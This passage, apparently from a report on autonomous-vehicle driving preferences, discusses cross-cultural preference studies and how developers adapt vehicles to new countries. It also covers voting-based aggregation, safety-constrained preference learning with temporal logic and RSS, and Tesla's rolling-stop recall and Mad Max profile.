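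Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a vehicle that doesn't always give way. When its path conflicted with a pedestrian's, it chose at random between full speed and half speed, with odds based on game theory. The randomness is meant to keep pedestrians from relying on the vehicle to yield. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the 27 pedestrians had to take small steps.

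The pedestrians won 57% of the contested moments, but this is weak evidence about exploitation because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss, which pushes the result towards an even split. The study also had no always-yielding vehicle for comparison.

The three emergency stops are more informative. The pedestrians involved said they had deliberately tested the person on board who could stop the vehicle, and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Three crossings out of about 540 are very little evidence, but these pedestrians were more aggressive because they expected the vehicle to stop, as the objection predicts.

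## Preferences across countries

The workers who compared drives for the Reasonable Crowd study had all driven in North America. Drivers in Tokyo or Panama City might have chosen differently, because a merge that seems polite in one country might seem pushy or timid in another. Researchers have far more data on whom people think a car should save in a crash than on how they think it should merge.

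### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest cross-cultural collection of human comparisons about vehicles. The study's website, launched in June 2016, showed visitors a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident. Visitors had to choose whether the car would stay on course and kill one group of up to five characters, or swerve and kill another. They made 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories.

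The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so the researchers estimated the influence of each factor by averaging over all the others. This estimate, called the average marginal component effect, was 0.49 for age, meaning the probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing older ones. One side always survives, so when young and old faced each other, visitors spared the young about 75% of the time. As with the Bradley–Terry model, the average can't distinguish mild agreement among people from a firm split between them.

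The researchers calculated all nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then grouped countries with similar results into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and some territories under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. These comparisons use standardized values, which show how a country differs from the average country, so a "weak" preference in one cluster can still be a clear majority preference.

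The visitors chose to take part, and they were probably more interested in technology than other people in their countries. The more a country resembles the United States in the World Values Survey, an independent measure of culture, the more its visitors answered like Americans (a correlation of 0.49). This suggests that the differences between countries are real, but it doesn't make the volunteers representative, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as definitive.

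### From crash victims to following distance

A planner that sets a following distance trades a few seconds of travel time against a small chance of a collision, without information about who would be hurt. In the Moral Machine, the deaths are certain, the victims' ages are known, and none of the nine factors is speed, distance or delay. As with the Berkeley program's questions, a comparison gives no information about a feature that is the same in both options. People in two countries could therefore give identical answers about victims even if those in one country prefer a one-second gap and those in the other prefer a two-second gap.

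Awad and colleagues argue that societies need to agree on principles for these dilemmas, however rare they are, because people won't buy or tolerate cars that follow principles they reject. They don't think the majority should simply get its way. In 2017, a German ethics commission ruled out distinctions by age, and Awad and colleagues say only that a government taking this position should expect a backlash when a car sacrifices a child.

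Their argument about risk is more relevant to ordinary driving. Even when a crash is only possible, a car has to divide the risk among the people around it, as when it chooses its lane position while passing between a cyclist and an oncoming lorry. But weights inferred from scenarios where death is certain may not apply to small probabilities. The finding closest to this case, a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, was about equally strong in all three clusters.

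Individual countries may still differ. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* found a much stronger preference for prioritizing pedestrians in Japan than in the UK. It suggests this may reflect communitarian values, news coverage of accidents, or lower car ownership.

### Preferences about ordinary driving

Large international surveys about automated cars often ask whether people would use one, not how it should drive. In *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, Saravanos (2026) analysed 18,603 answers from 17 countries about cars that drive themselves under certain conditions but need a driver ready to take over. People's intention to use one depended mainly on whether they expected it to be useful, socially supported and enjoyable.

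Edelmann, Stümper and Petzoldt (2021), in *Cross-cultural differences in the acceptance of decisions of automated vehicles*, gave people in China, Germany, Japan and the United States four short descriptions of an automated car that either overtook or stayed in its lane, and hindered another driver a lot or a little. Americans and Germans rejected decisions that hindered the other driver a lot, and preferred overtaking when the hindrance was low. Japanese participants rejected decisions that hindered others. Chinese participants accepted all four decisions about equally.

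The Chinese result may mean that hindering others matters less to drivers in China, but it may also reflect general enthusiasm for the technology. People who like the idea of an automated car may rate almost any decision highly. *Analysis of Cross-Cultural Trust and Vehicle Operation Metrics for Self-Driving Cars* (Tolbert and Nojoumian, 2026) cites a 2020 Deloitte survey in which Chinese consumers trusted self-driving cars more than people in most of the other countries did.

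Tolbert and Nojoumian surveyed people in three countries about speed, lane changes, acceleration and overtaking. They asked first about the respondent's own driving and then about a self-driving car, and scored the answers from 0 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive).

| Country | Respondents | Own driving, average | Preferred self-driving car, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
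| Germany | 66 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Panama | 41 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Cliff's delta measures how much preferences differ between two countries. For the United States and Panama, it is the chance that a randomly chosen American wants a more aggressive car than a randomly chosen Panamanian does, minus the chance of the reverse. It was 0.35 for the United States against Panama and 0.31 for Germany against Panama. Americans and Germans hardly differed (0.06).

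These differences are suggestive at best. Neither contrast with Panama would remain significant under a stricter correction for the researchers' 15 comparisons. The researchers recruited the Panamanian respondents through local contacts, and these respondents were about seven years older on average than the others. The differences between countries mostly persisted after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and education. Panamanians also described their own driving as calmer, so they may want a car that suits the roads they know.

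Preferences varied much more within each country than between countries. Country accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how aggressively people wanted the car to drive, according to a calculation from the published averages and standard deviations. Developers would therefore learn rather little about a person's preference from knowing where they live.

### One merge, two motorways

Even when people experience the driving, it is hard to separate the effects of culture from those of roads. *Comparing implicit communication via longitudinal driving dynamics* (Ehrhardt, Merat and colleagues, 2024) reports similar simulator experiments with 32 drivers in Germany and 27 in the UK. Participants met another car at a motorway slip road, and the other car sped up, kept its speed or slowed down. They rated how critical the situation was and how cooperatively the other car behaved.

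When the other car was merging from the slip road, drivers in both countries rated slowing down as its most cooperative and least critical behaviour. The effect of the other car's behaviour was large, and in the UK it explained 62% of the relevant variation in cooperation ratings. When the participants themselves were merging, German drivers rated a motorway car that slowed down as the most cooperative, but in the UK the other car's behaviour had no significant overall effect (9% of the variation).

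The researchers caution against attributing this to nationality. British slip roads usually have two lanes and German ones usually have one, and the simulated roads reproduced that difference. The speed limits (113 km/h in the UK experiment and 130 km/h in the German one) and the simulators also differed. The researchers therefore analysed the two samples separately.

When another car was merging, UK participants left much larger time gaps than German participants. The reported statistics for automated cars imply that the two groups' averages were roughly seven standard deviations apart. Preferences are unlikely to differ that much between two neighbouring European countries, so the roads or the simulators probably caused most of the difference.

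Participants' preferences also depended on how the researchers asked about them. In a questionnaire after the drive, participants chose the behaviour they most wanted from the other car. UK drivers most often wanted a merging car to accelerate, although they had just rated slowing down as more cooperative. German drivers wanted a car already on the motorway to accelerate or keep its speed, which also contradicted their ratings. A developer would therefore program different behaviour depending on whether they relied on the questionnaire or the ratings.

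### Yielding at intersections

With virtual reality, researchers can test drivers in different countries on the same road. In *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression*, DiPirro, Devonport and colleagues (2025) studied 42 pairs of drivers in Israel and 43 pairs in New York using a shared simulator. They analysed encounters in which both drivers turned left from opposite directions at an intersection without signs. For each driver, they estimated how strongly acceleration depended on the distance to the other car.

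In both New York and Israel, the car that arrived first nearly always went first. But on the approach, New Yorkers tended to accelerate when there was more distance between the cars, while Israelis tended to slow down (p = 0.02). The researchers suggest that New Yorkers were using the empty space and Israelis were hesitating, so a car that accelerates towards an intersection might surprise Israeli drivers more. This is weak evidence because it comes from only about 25 usable encounters in each place and is one of many estimates the researchers compared. The encounters also don't measure how people want an automated car to drive, only how they drive themselves.

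Yielding to pedestrians also depends on law and habit. According to *eHMI*, a review of external displays for automated vehicles, German drivers are very willing to yield where pedestrians have priority, while pedestrians in China prefer to wait until a vehicle stops because they don't trust it to yield. A car that slows gently and relies on the pedestrian to walk might therefore work in Munich but cause a standoff in Shanghai. This doesn't imply that Chinese pedestrians like abrupt stops, and their preference for waiting could change if drivers yielded more reliably. None of these studies compared how people want a car to use its horn.

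### What developers do in a new country

Waymo began preparing for London on a closed course. Waymo (2026) reports that local professionals then drove its cars for tens of thousands of miles in the city, and that it trained its software on the recordings in a simulated London. In April 2026, it began autonomous driving there with specialists behind the wheel. In Tokyo, Waymo has used drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu to collect data. Holt (2026), in *Waymo is expanding to Germany, with service in Munich planned for 2027*, reports that Waymo has set up subsidiaries in several European countries.

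Waymo has to learn some local facts. Its chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, told Koopman in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* that sirens and the meaning of flashing lights vary from city to city. Other data concern passengers' preferences. Panigrahi said that passengers going to the same pub sometimes want to stop at the door and sometimes a block away, depending on the time of day. Neither kind of data shows whether other Londoners find the cars considerate. Residents of a narrow street in Shoreditch complained that Waymo's cars kept reversing down it at night. The company says its cars now avoid the street because it has enough data from there.

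The British company Wayve relies more on a single model for all countries. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that the company first tried its software in the United States without American training data. Performance improved fivefold after 100 hours of local data and 40-fold after another 400. In Japan, according to EVMagz, performance doubled within a month with only 1% local data. These are Wayve's own figures, and multiples mean little without a starting point. A 40-fold improvement could mean going from one error per kilometre to one every 40 kilometres, or from one every 100 kilometres to one every 4,000.

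Wayve also reports, in results published by Automotive World, that training on data from the UK, the United States and Germany improved performance in every region more than training on local data alone. This is plausible for skills that every country requires, such as noticing a braking car. Similarly, Waymo's raters scored a planner trained only on Japanese driving almost as highly as one trained on Waymo's recordings. But Wayve (2025) goes further and says one model can scale across "driving cultures". A car can't learn how large a gap British drivers want from German data, even though that data can make it better at judging gaps in Britain.

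There is more outside evidence about Tesla's launch in China. Notebookcheck reports that, according to Elon Musk, China didn't allow the company to export training video and the US government didn't allow it to train its software in China. Tesla therefore used publicly available videos of Chinese streets to teach the software about local signs and rules. *Elon Musk’s dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that Musk also named bus lanes as a particular obstacle.

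Automotive World reports that a Chinese car blogger received seven fines in one test drive after a limited version of the driver-assistance system launched in February 2025. The car drove in bicycle lanes, crossed solid lines and went straight on from turning lanes. In a separate test described by Carscoops, reviewers counted 34 traffic violations and 24 driver interventions. A year later, Internet Info Agency (2026) found that some owners praised the system for driving like a human, while others were still sharing their traffic tickets.

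These reports are better evidence than a company's own measure, though reviewers choose their routes and owners are more likely to post about a fine than an uneventful trip. They show that the system had not fully learned local traffic law. This failure differs from merging too boldly for local taste, because collecting preferences would not have taught the system where the bus lanes are.

### When two countries want opposite things

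Suppose that 60% of people in one country and 40% in another prefer the bolder of two merges. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the first country's answers gives the bolder merge a reward advantage of ln(60/40), or 0.41. In the second country, the advantage is −0.41. If each country supplies half the answers, the pooled data split 50–50 and the fitted advantage is zero, which implies indifference even though each country has a clear majority.

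When one country supplies more data than another, the pooled model favours that country's preferences. If the first country supplies 80% of the answers, 56% of the pooled answers favour the bolder merge, and the car merges boldly in both countries. The imbalance was much greater in the Moral Machine, whose samples for the 130 countries ranged from 101 to 448,125 respondents. Awad and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison of countries by estimating each country's preferences separately.

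| Policy | Satisfied in the first country | Satisfied in the second country |
|---|---|---|
| Bolder merge everywhere | 60% | 40% |
| More cautious merge everywhere | 40% | 60% |
| Each country's majority choice | 60% | 60% |

Separate models are clearly better here, but they still give 40% of people in each country a merge they don't want. In this example, the difference between the countries accounts for only 4% of the variation in people's answers. Personal settings could help more than national ones, at least where the choice mainly affects the passenger.

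Separate models also need enough answers from each country. With 100 independent answers, a measured preference of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the true figure could be close to an even split. A developer can reduce this problem by fitting one shared reward and adding an adjustment for each country that stays small unless the local answers support a larger one. A country with little data then gets a reward close to the shared one.

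Choosing which country's model to use is harder when the passenger is from abroad. When a Panamanian passenger rides in Germany, the car could reasonably follow Panamanian preferences for acceleration, because the passenger feels it. But the gap the car leaves when merging mainly affects German drivers, who expect German behaviour. The car could therefore use comfort settings from the passenger's home country and courtesy settings from the country it is driving in.

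### A common minimum and a vote

Developers could also set a minimum that applies everywhere and let local preferences decide the rest. Suppose people in three countries typically prefer following gaps of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. A minimum of 1.2 seconds would overrule only the country that prefers 1.0. Using the most cautious preference everywhere would impose 2.0 seconds on all three, and other drivers might keep cutting into the gap. The minimum should come from evidence about crashes, since people's preferences don't show which gap is safe. Censi and colleagues proposed a similar division, in which people write the safety rules and local data determine the details.

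Voting is another way to combine conflicting preferences, such as people's different rankings of three ways of merging, but the result depends on how the votes are counted.

| Voters | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Ahead, small gap | Ahead, larger gap | Behind |
| 35 | Behind | Ahead, larger gap | Ahead, small gap |
| 25 | Ahead, larger gap | Behind | Ahead, small gap |

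If only favourites count, the small gap wins with 40 votes, even though the other 60 people like it least. The larger gap wins both of its head-to-head votes, by 60 to 40 against the small gap and 65 to 35 against merging behind. The Borda count, which gives two points for a favourite and one for a second choice, also picks the larger gap, with 125 points against 95 for merging behind and 80 for the small gap.

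A pooled Bradley–Terry model is already a voting method of this kind. If people compare every pair equally often, it ranks the options in the same order as the Borda count. But it can only rank the options in the comparisons. If the developer never shows people the larger gap, merging behind beats the small gap by 60 to 40, and nobody finds out that the larger gap is a compromise.

Head-to-head votes may also produce no overall winner. If voters split into three equal groups with different rankings, the small gap can beat the larger gap, the larger gap can beat merging behind, and merging behind can beat the small gap, each by two to one.

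None of these methods accounts for how much is at stake for each voter. For example, 60 drivers who would each save two seconds by passing cyclists closely could outvote 40 cyclists who would be in danger. A common minimum passing distance would protect the cyclists, but only if it is not put to the same vote.

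## Preference learning that keeps safety rules fixed

Software that learns driving preferences as a weighted sum can trade away a cyclist's minimum passing distance for speed. Karagulle and colleagues at the University of Michigan and the Toyota Research Institute prevent this by writing the traffic rules as a logical formula and letting people's comparisons change only the weights inside it. Their standard example is the rolling stop, which some drivers prefer to a full stop even though it is illegal. The method can learn how a passenger likes to approach a stop sign, but no set of comparisons can make it rank a rolling stop above a full one.

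### Turning a rule into a number

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for statements about measurements that change over time, such as speed and position. It joins simple comparisons ("speed is at most 50 km/h") with "and", "or" and "not", and adds words for time such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

A drive's robustness for a rule is a number that is positive when the drive meets the rule and negative when the drive breaks it. If the limit is 50 km/h, a drive that peaks at 46 has a robustness of 4, and one that peaks at 53 has −3. "Always" uses the value at the worst moment of the drive, and "eventually" uses the value at the best. "And" uses the lower of two values, and "or" uses the higher.

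*Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) adds positive weights to the parts of a formula but assumes the weights are already known. Karagulle and colleagues learn the weights from pairwise comparisons.

Suppose a car passing a cyclist must obey two rules, a minimum passing distance and a speed limit. Margin 1 is the distance it leaves beyond the minimum, in metres, and margin 2 is how far its speed is below the limit, in metres per second.

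score = smaller of (w₁ × margin 1) and (w₂ × margin 2)

| Drive | Margin 1 | Margin 2 | Score with weights (1, 1) | Score with weights (3, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: closer and slower | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| T: wider and faster | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| U: too close, very slow | −0.1 | 5 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

T wins with equal weights, and S wins with the other pair, which suits someone who would rather pass slowly than leave more room. U is 10 centimetres too close, so no positive weights can make its score positive. Multiplying a negative margin by a positive weight leaves it negative, and the smaller of two numbers is negative if either of them is. Each step of a longer formula preserves the sign in the same way, so a drive that violates the formula always ranks below one that satisfies it. A plain sum of the margins would rank U first, with a score of 4.9.

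These weights are harder to interpret than the weights in a sum. The formula takes the lower product, so with weights (3, 0.5), speed decides the scores of both S and T even though it has the smaller weight. An engineer might wrongly conclude from the 3 that the cyclist matters most.

The guarantee also covers only the ranking of legal drives above illegal ones. Suppose the car has two options left, passing the cyclist half a metre too close (margins −0.5 and 1) or exceeding the speed limit by 0.8 m/s (margins 1 and −0.8). With equal weights, the close pass scores higher (−0.5 against −0.8), but with weights (3, 0.5), speeding does (−0.4 against −1.5). The passenger's taste would then determine which rule the car breaks, whereas a rulebook would have settled this in advance.

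### The stop-sign and pedestrian studies

*A Preference Learning Approach to Develop Safe and Personalizable Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2023 draft of the same work by Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, reports tests of the method in two simulated scenarios. In one, a car approached a stop sign. In the other, it approached a crossing while a pedestrian was on the road, and could either stop or slow down enough to let her cross. Four people took part in each scenario, and each person compared 50 pairs of drives, all of which obeyed the formula. The published version reports eight participants in its pilot study.

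The researchers fitted the weights to 35 of each person's answers, used them to predict the other 15, and repeated this with ten random splits. Their simplest method draws 1,000 random sets of weights and keeps the set that agrees with the most answers.

| Method | Stop sign, fitted answers | Stop sign, new answers | Pedestrian, fitted answers | Pedestrian, new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal logic, random sampling | 79% | 71% | 83% | 81% |
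| Temporal logic, gradient search | 77% | 67% | not run | not run |
| Bradley–Terry model | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |
| Support vector machine | 71% | 66% | 79% | 80% |

The support vector machine, a standard classifier, learned to tell preferred drives from rejected ones. The differences at the pedestrian crossing are too small to mean much with about 200 answers. At the stop sign, the Bradley–Terry model clearly did worse on new answers, but its inputs were the frequencies in each drive's recorded signals, and it might have done better with features like those in the Berkeley program. So fixing the rules did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but it is less clear whether doing so improved accuracy.

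The researchers then simulated 100 drives that broke the stop-sign rule and paired each with a legal one. The temporal-logic method chose the legal drive every time, as it is mathematically guaranteed to do. After training on legal drives only, the Bradley–Terry model chose the legal drive in 17% of pairs and the support vector machine in 15%. Both models may have favored the illegal drives because those drives exaggerated something that participants had liked. Adding 50 pairs with an illegal drive to the training data raised these figures to 94% and 98%.

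This shows how badly a learned preference can behave outside its training data, but an engineer could fix the problem without learning weights in temporal logic, by first rejecting illegal drives with the formula and then ranking the rest with a Bradley–Terry model. The better argument for the combined method is that one formula both ranks drives and can be used directly in software that computes new ones.

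### Twelve questions instead of fifty

Even 50 pairs could overwhelm participants, so the researchers next let the software choose its questions. *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, 2024) combines the formula with the Berkeley approach, using the weighted score as the reward. The program selects the questions with the highest expected information gain and uses the answers to choose among many candidate sets of weights. In simulations, the typical run needed 10 questions, compared with about 25 when the questions were random.

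Professional racing drivers recorded 17 drives for each of two scenes, a stop sign with a pedestrian crossing and a highway overtake. Eleven people then sat in a driving simulator with its motion switched off and answered up to 12 questions per scene. The researchers discarded one person's overtaking data, which left 21 cases.

The learned weights matched 94% of the answers used to fit them. As a check, each participant compared the drive the program ranked highest with the lowest-ranked drive, the middle-ranked drive and a random one. Participants preferred the top-ranked drive 79% of the time, or 86% when the program had reached its confidence threshold. Both rates are well above the 50% expected from guessing, but the check had only 63 answers, and choosing between the best and worst drives should be easy. The study did not compare the method with any other.

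The program's low confidence was a useful warning. In three of the four cases where it ended below its confidence threshold, the participant agreed with at most one of its three predictions. A car could respond to low confidence by keeping its standard driving style.

The researchers also proved a weak lower limit on how well the chosen weights fit the answers. With the study's settings, the chosen weights must agree with the best-fitting candidate on at least 56% of the questions asked, or seven out of 12. The researchers left the last step, having the car compute new drives from the learned formula, to future work, so participants never saw a drive made for them by the system.

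### Tastes that a formula can't express

*Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) examines which rankings the weights can produce. In one example, a two-rule formula like the one above ranks four drives that trade one margin against the other. The paper lists seven of the 24 possible orders as achievable, although a direct calculation gives only six. The formula can represent a preference for either extreme or for a compromise, but not a preference for both extremes over the compromises. Joining the formula to a copy of itself with "or" makes all 24 orders possible without changing which drives count as legal.

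The 2024 study similarly included comfort limits on acceleration and jerk in its formula to give the program more weights to adjust. The limits ruled out almost nothing, because any reasonable drive would meet them.

Good predictions depend on a good formula, even with a better way to fit the weights. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) replaced random sampling with an optimization method that can find the best weights, given enough time. They tested it on Formula 1 results at Monza, training on three past races and predicting the order of pairs of cars in the 2025 race. Among cars that finished, the new method fitted the past races better than random sampling (92.9% against 86.7%) but predicted the 2025 race no better (81.7% against 82.5%). When they included cars that dropped out and removed lap times from the formula,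 accuracy was 90.2% on the past races and 64.7% on the 2025 race. The researchers acknowledge that the method depends on experts who can write suitable formulas.

### Tuning comfort inside a constrained planner

Engineers can also keep the rules out of the score by making them constraints. Many planners use a cost function to rank trajectories and choose the one with the lowest cost among those that satisfy the constraints. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) lets preferences change only the cost function. Its constraints cover the road edges, top speed and tyre grip. The cost is travel time plus five weighted penalties, for speeding up, braking, cornering and two kinds of jerk. A passenger who dislikes braking can raise the braking penalty by any amount, but the car must still stay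 on the road.

The learning method, preferential Bayesian optimization, treats the passenger's satisfaction as an unknown function of the five weights and assumes only that similar settings give similar satisfaction. After each comparison, it updates its estimate of the function and its uncertainty about each setting. It then looks for two new settings to try, the better of which is likely to be very good. By contrast, the Berkeley program's search for informative questions could produce drives that nobody would want, which is a bigger problem when the passenger has to sit through them.

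Theiner and colleagues found that the standard method needed an impractical number of drives to tune more than three weights. They therefore gave it prior information from 22 laps of a 2.4-kilometre test track, which skilled drivers had recorded in five styles. A "virtual decision-maker" built from four of the styles supplied 243 comparisons before the passenger answered any questions. In one run, the standard method took about 60 comparisons, or about 288 kilometres of driving at two laps per comparison, to match what the informed version achieved with its first.

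The passenger in this experiment was also simulated, built from the fifth driving style in the same way as the virtual decision-maker. Real passengers may be harder to predict from recorded driving, since many don't want a car that drives as people do. The track had no other traffic, so the experiment didn't test the constraints around other road users, such as cyclists.

By contrast, *Drive My Way* (Wang et al.) includes safety as a term in the reward, so gains in efficiency or comfort can outweigh it. Expert review of the weights makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

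### A separate check on following distance

A third design adds an independent check on the car's behaviour without changing the planner. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced the best-known version, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye promotes. Its rules cover following distance, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding crashes. Mobileye says that when the gap to the car in front falls below the minimum, the automated car brakes until it has restored the gap or stopped.

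*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the minimum following distance as

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at rate a throughout its reaction time and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max.

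Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 metres while reacting and 21²/8 = 55.1 metres while braking. The front car needs 20²/16 = 25 metres to stop. The minimum gap is therefore 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of travel at 20 m/s.

The car can follow a passenger's preference for a three-second gap but not for a one-second gap. The minimum gap depends heavily on the assumed values, so whoever chooses them will influence following distance more than most passengers will. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the minimum falls to 22 metres, and the one-second gap of 20 metres is only 2 metres too short.

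The check works with any planner, including a neural network whose learned preferences nobody can interpret. But the planner also has to take the limit into account. If it keeps aiming for a 20-metre gap, the check will keep braking, and the passenger will get a ride that doesn't match anyone's answers.

### Safety scores that choose the training pairs

The planner in *DriveDPO* assigns probabilities to 8,192 candidate trajectories and takes the most probable one, without applying a fixed rule while driving. In training, it first learns to favour trajectories that are both close to the recorded human drive and high on PDMS, the rule-based driving score.

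Direct preference optimization then refines the planner using automatically generated pairs. For each scene, the software draws 1,024 samples from the planner. The winner is the sample with the best combination of human likeness and PDMS. The loser is the sample closest to the human drive among those with a PDMS below 0.3, most of which hit something or leave the road. The pairs therefore teach the planner to reject driving that looks human but is dangerous. Training on these pairs raised PDMS from 88.8 to 90.0. Using the worst sample as the loser instead gave 89.3.

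The planner still left the drivable area in 1.9% of test scenes, or about 230 of roughly 12,000, while the recorded human drivers never did. Preference training makes a dangerous trajectory less probable than a safe one in scenes like those in its training data, but it doesn't prevent the planner from choosing a dangerous one in a new scene. A version trained only on PDMS, the rule-based score, did worse on the collision check than one trained only to imitate people (95.3 against 97.6), which the researchers attribute to aggressive driving.

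| Design | Role of the safety rules | Can other goals outweigh them? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted temporal logic | Make the score positive or negative | Not if at least one candidate drive is legal |
| Constrained planner | Limit the choice of trajectories | Not if the planner can find one within the limits |
| RSS | Override the planner | Not if the car brakes as the formula assumes |
| *Drive My Way* | One term in the reward | Yes |
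| *DriveDPO* | Select the training pairs | Yes |

The first three designs should be easier to approve, because an authority could examine one set of rules instead of testing every passenger's settings. Developers can also combine these designs, for example by using temporal logic to rank the drives that RSS allows.

### What the fixed rules miss

This kind of guarantee covers only the rules someone has written down. The 2024 stop sign formula requires the car to stay at least 2 metres from the pedestrian and to stand still at some point, but it doesn't specify where, so a car that ran the stop sign and stopped further down the road would satisfy it. The overtaking formula refers only to the vehicle being overtaken, so it would not penalize cutting off a car coming up from behind. The drives in the study presumably avoided both problems, but a planner that searches for high scores could find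 such gaps.

Whether a drive satisfies the rules also depends on what the car perceives. If it overestimates its distance from the cyclist by 20 centimetres, drive U's margin becomes +0.1, and the illegal pass counts as legal. Errors can also make an acceptable drive count as a violation. In the 2024 study, adding a little random noise to one participant's fourth-favourite drive made it break the formula and moved it to last place. The researchers see this as a sign that the method responds to safety violations, but sensor noise could make it reject good driving in the same way.

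RSS also relies on assumptions about other people. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which checks the model with formal proofs, describes how the safe distance allows for worst-case behaviour during the reaction time. But this covers only the worst behaviour within the assumed limits. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly, the rear car in the example needs 65 metres, not 40. RSS is meant to ensure that the automated car doesn't cause an accident, but the car could still be involved in one.

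Strict rules can also forbid sensible driving. The annotators for DriveJudge approved of a driver who crossed a double yellow line to get around a stopped truck. A formula that always forbids crossing the line would rank that drive below waiting behind the truck, however long the wait, and no passenger's answers could change the ranking. Karagulle and colleagues showed participants only legal drives, so their studies didn't measure how often people would prefer a drive that reasonably breaks a rule.

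Engineers have to write exceptions into the rules themselves. For example, RSS lets a car leave its lane to avoid a crash if doing so doesn't cause another. In temporal logic, an engineer could write "stay in the lane, or the lane is blocked and the oncoming lane is clear". Someone then has to define "blocked", including how long a truck must stand still before it counts as blocking the lane. If the definition is too loose, the car may pull out around a truck that is only waiting for a pedestrian.

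## Human-like driving on public roads

Karagulle and colleagues used the rolling stop as their example of a preference that a car should never satisfy. Tesla had already offered it as a setting. On October 20, 2020, the company sent a small group of customers a software update that let their cars go through all-way stop intersections without stopping. The function was part of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates but requires an attentive driver, so it counts as driver assistance, not an ADS.

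### The rolling stop and its seven conditions

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) lists seven conditions for a rolling stop. The driver had to have enabled the function, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h) with sufficient visibility. Every road into the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars nearby, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

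Rolling through at 5.6 mph instead of stopping saved the driver only about 1.7 seconds, assuming the car brakes and accelerates at 1.5 m/s². The main weakness is that two of the conditions depend on detection. If the software misses a cyclist, the condition meant to protect that cyclist is wrongly met. A full stop gives the car and its driver a little more time to detect the cyclist.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, met with Tesla about the function on January 10 and 19, 2022, and Tesla decided on a recall the next day. The recall covered 53,822 cars. Tesla estimated that all of them had the defect, because the software was working as its engineers had intended. Another software update disabled the function. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* calls the recall proactive, although it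 followed the two meetings with NHTSA.

In its acknowledgement of the recall, NHTSA (2022) briefly explained that the defect raised the risk of a crash when a car fails to stop at a stop sign, but it did not estimate by how much. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from 15 months of use, and NHTSA evidently did not think it had to wait for a crash. The lack of known crashes is weak evidence of safety because the report doesn't say how many rolling stops the cars made.

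Tesla could remove the rolling stop easily because engineers had written it as a separate function. A planner trained to copy recorded driving could learn the same behavior from the recordings. Regulators would then have no explicit 5.6 mph limit to inspect, and developers would have to retrain the planner or add a fixed rule to override the behavior because they couldn't switch it off.

### A speed profile called Mad Max

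Tesla also lets drivers choose among named speed profiles. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* quotes Tesla as saying that the Mad Max profile has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the Hurry profile. Tesla had tested a Mad Max mode in 2018 and withdrawn it after a public outcry, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*. Tesla released the new version on October 16, 2025.

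EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla's 'Mad Max' FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025) describes how Tesla promoted the Mad Max profile for drivers who are running late. Drivers soon reported on social media that their cars were exceeding speed limits. Such posts show that the speeding happened but not how often. Like STAGE's slider, the profile combines traits that people may want separately.

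NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the profile and said that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle" (Claims Journal, 2025). This is reasonable, since the driver picked the profile and can read the speedometer, but the profile also affects people in other cars and at pedestrian crossings, who didn't pick it.

### The investigation of traffic violations

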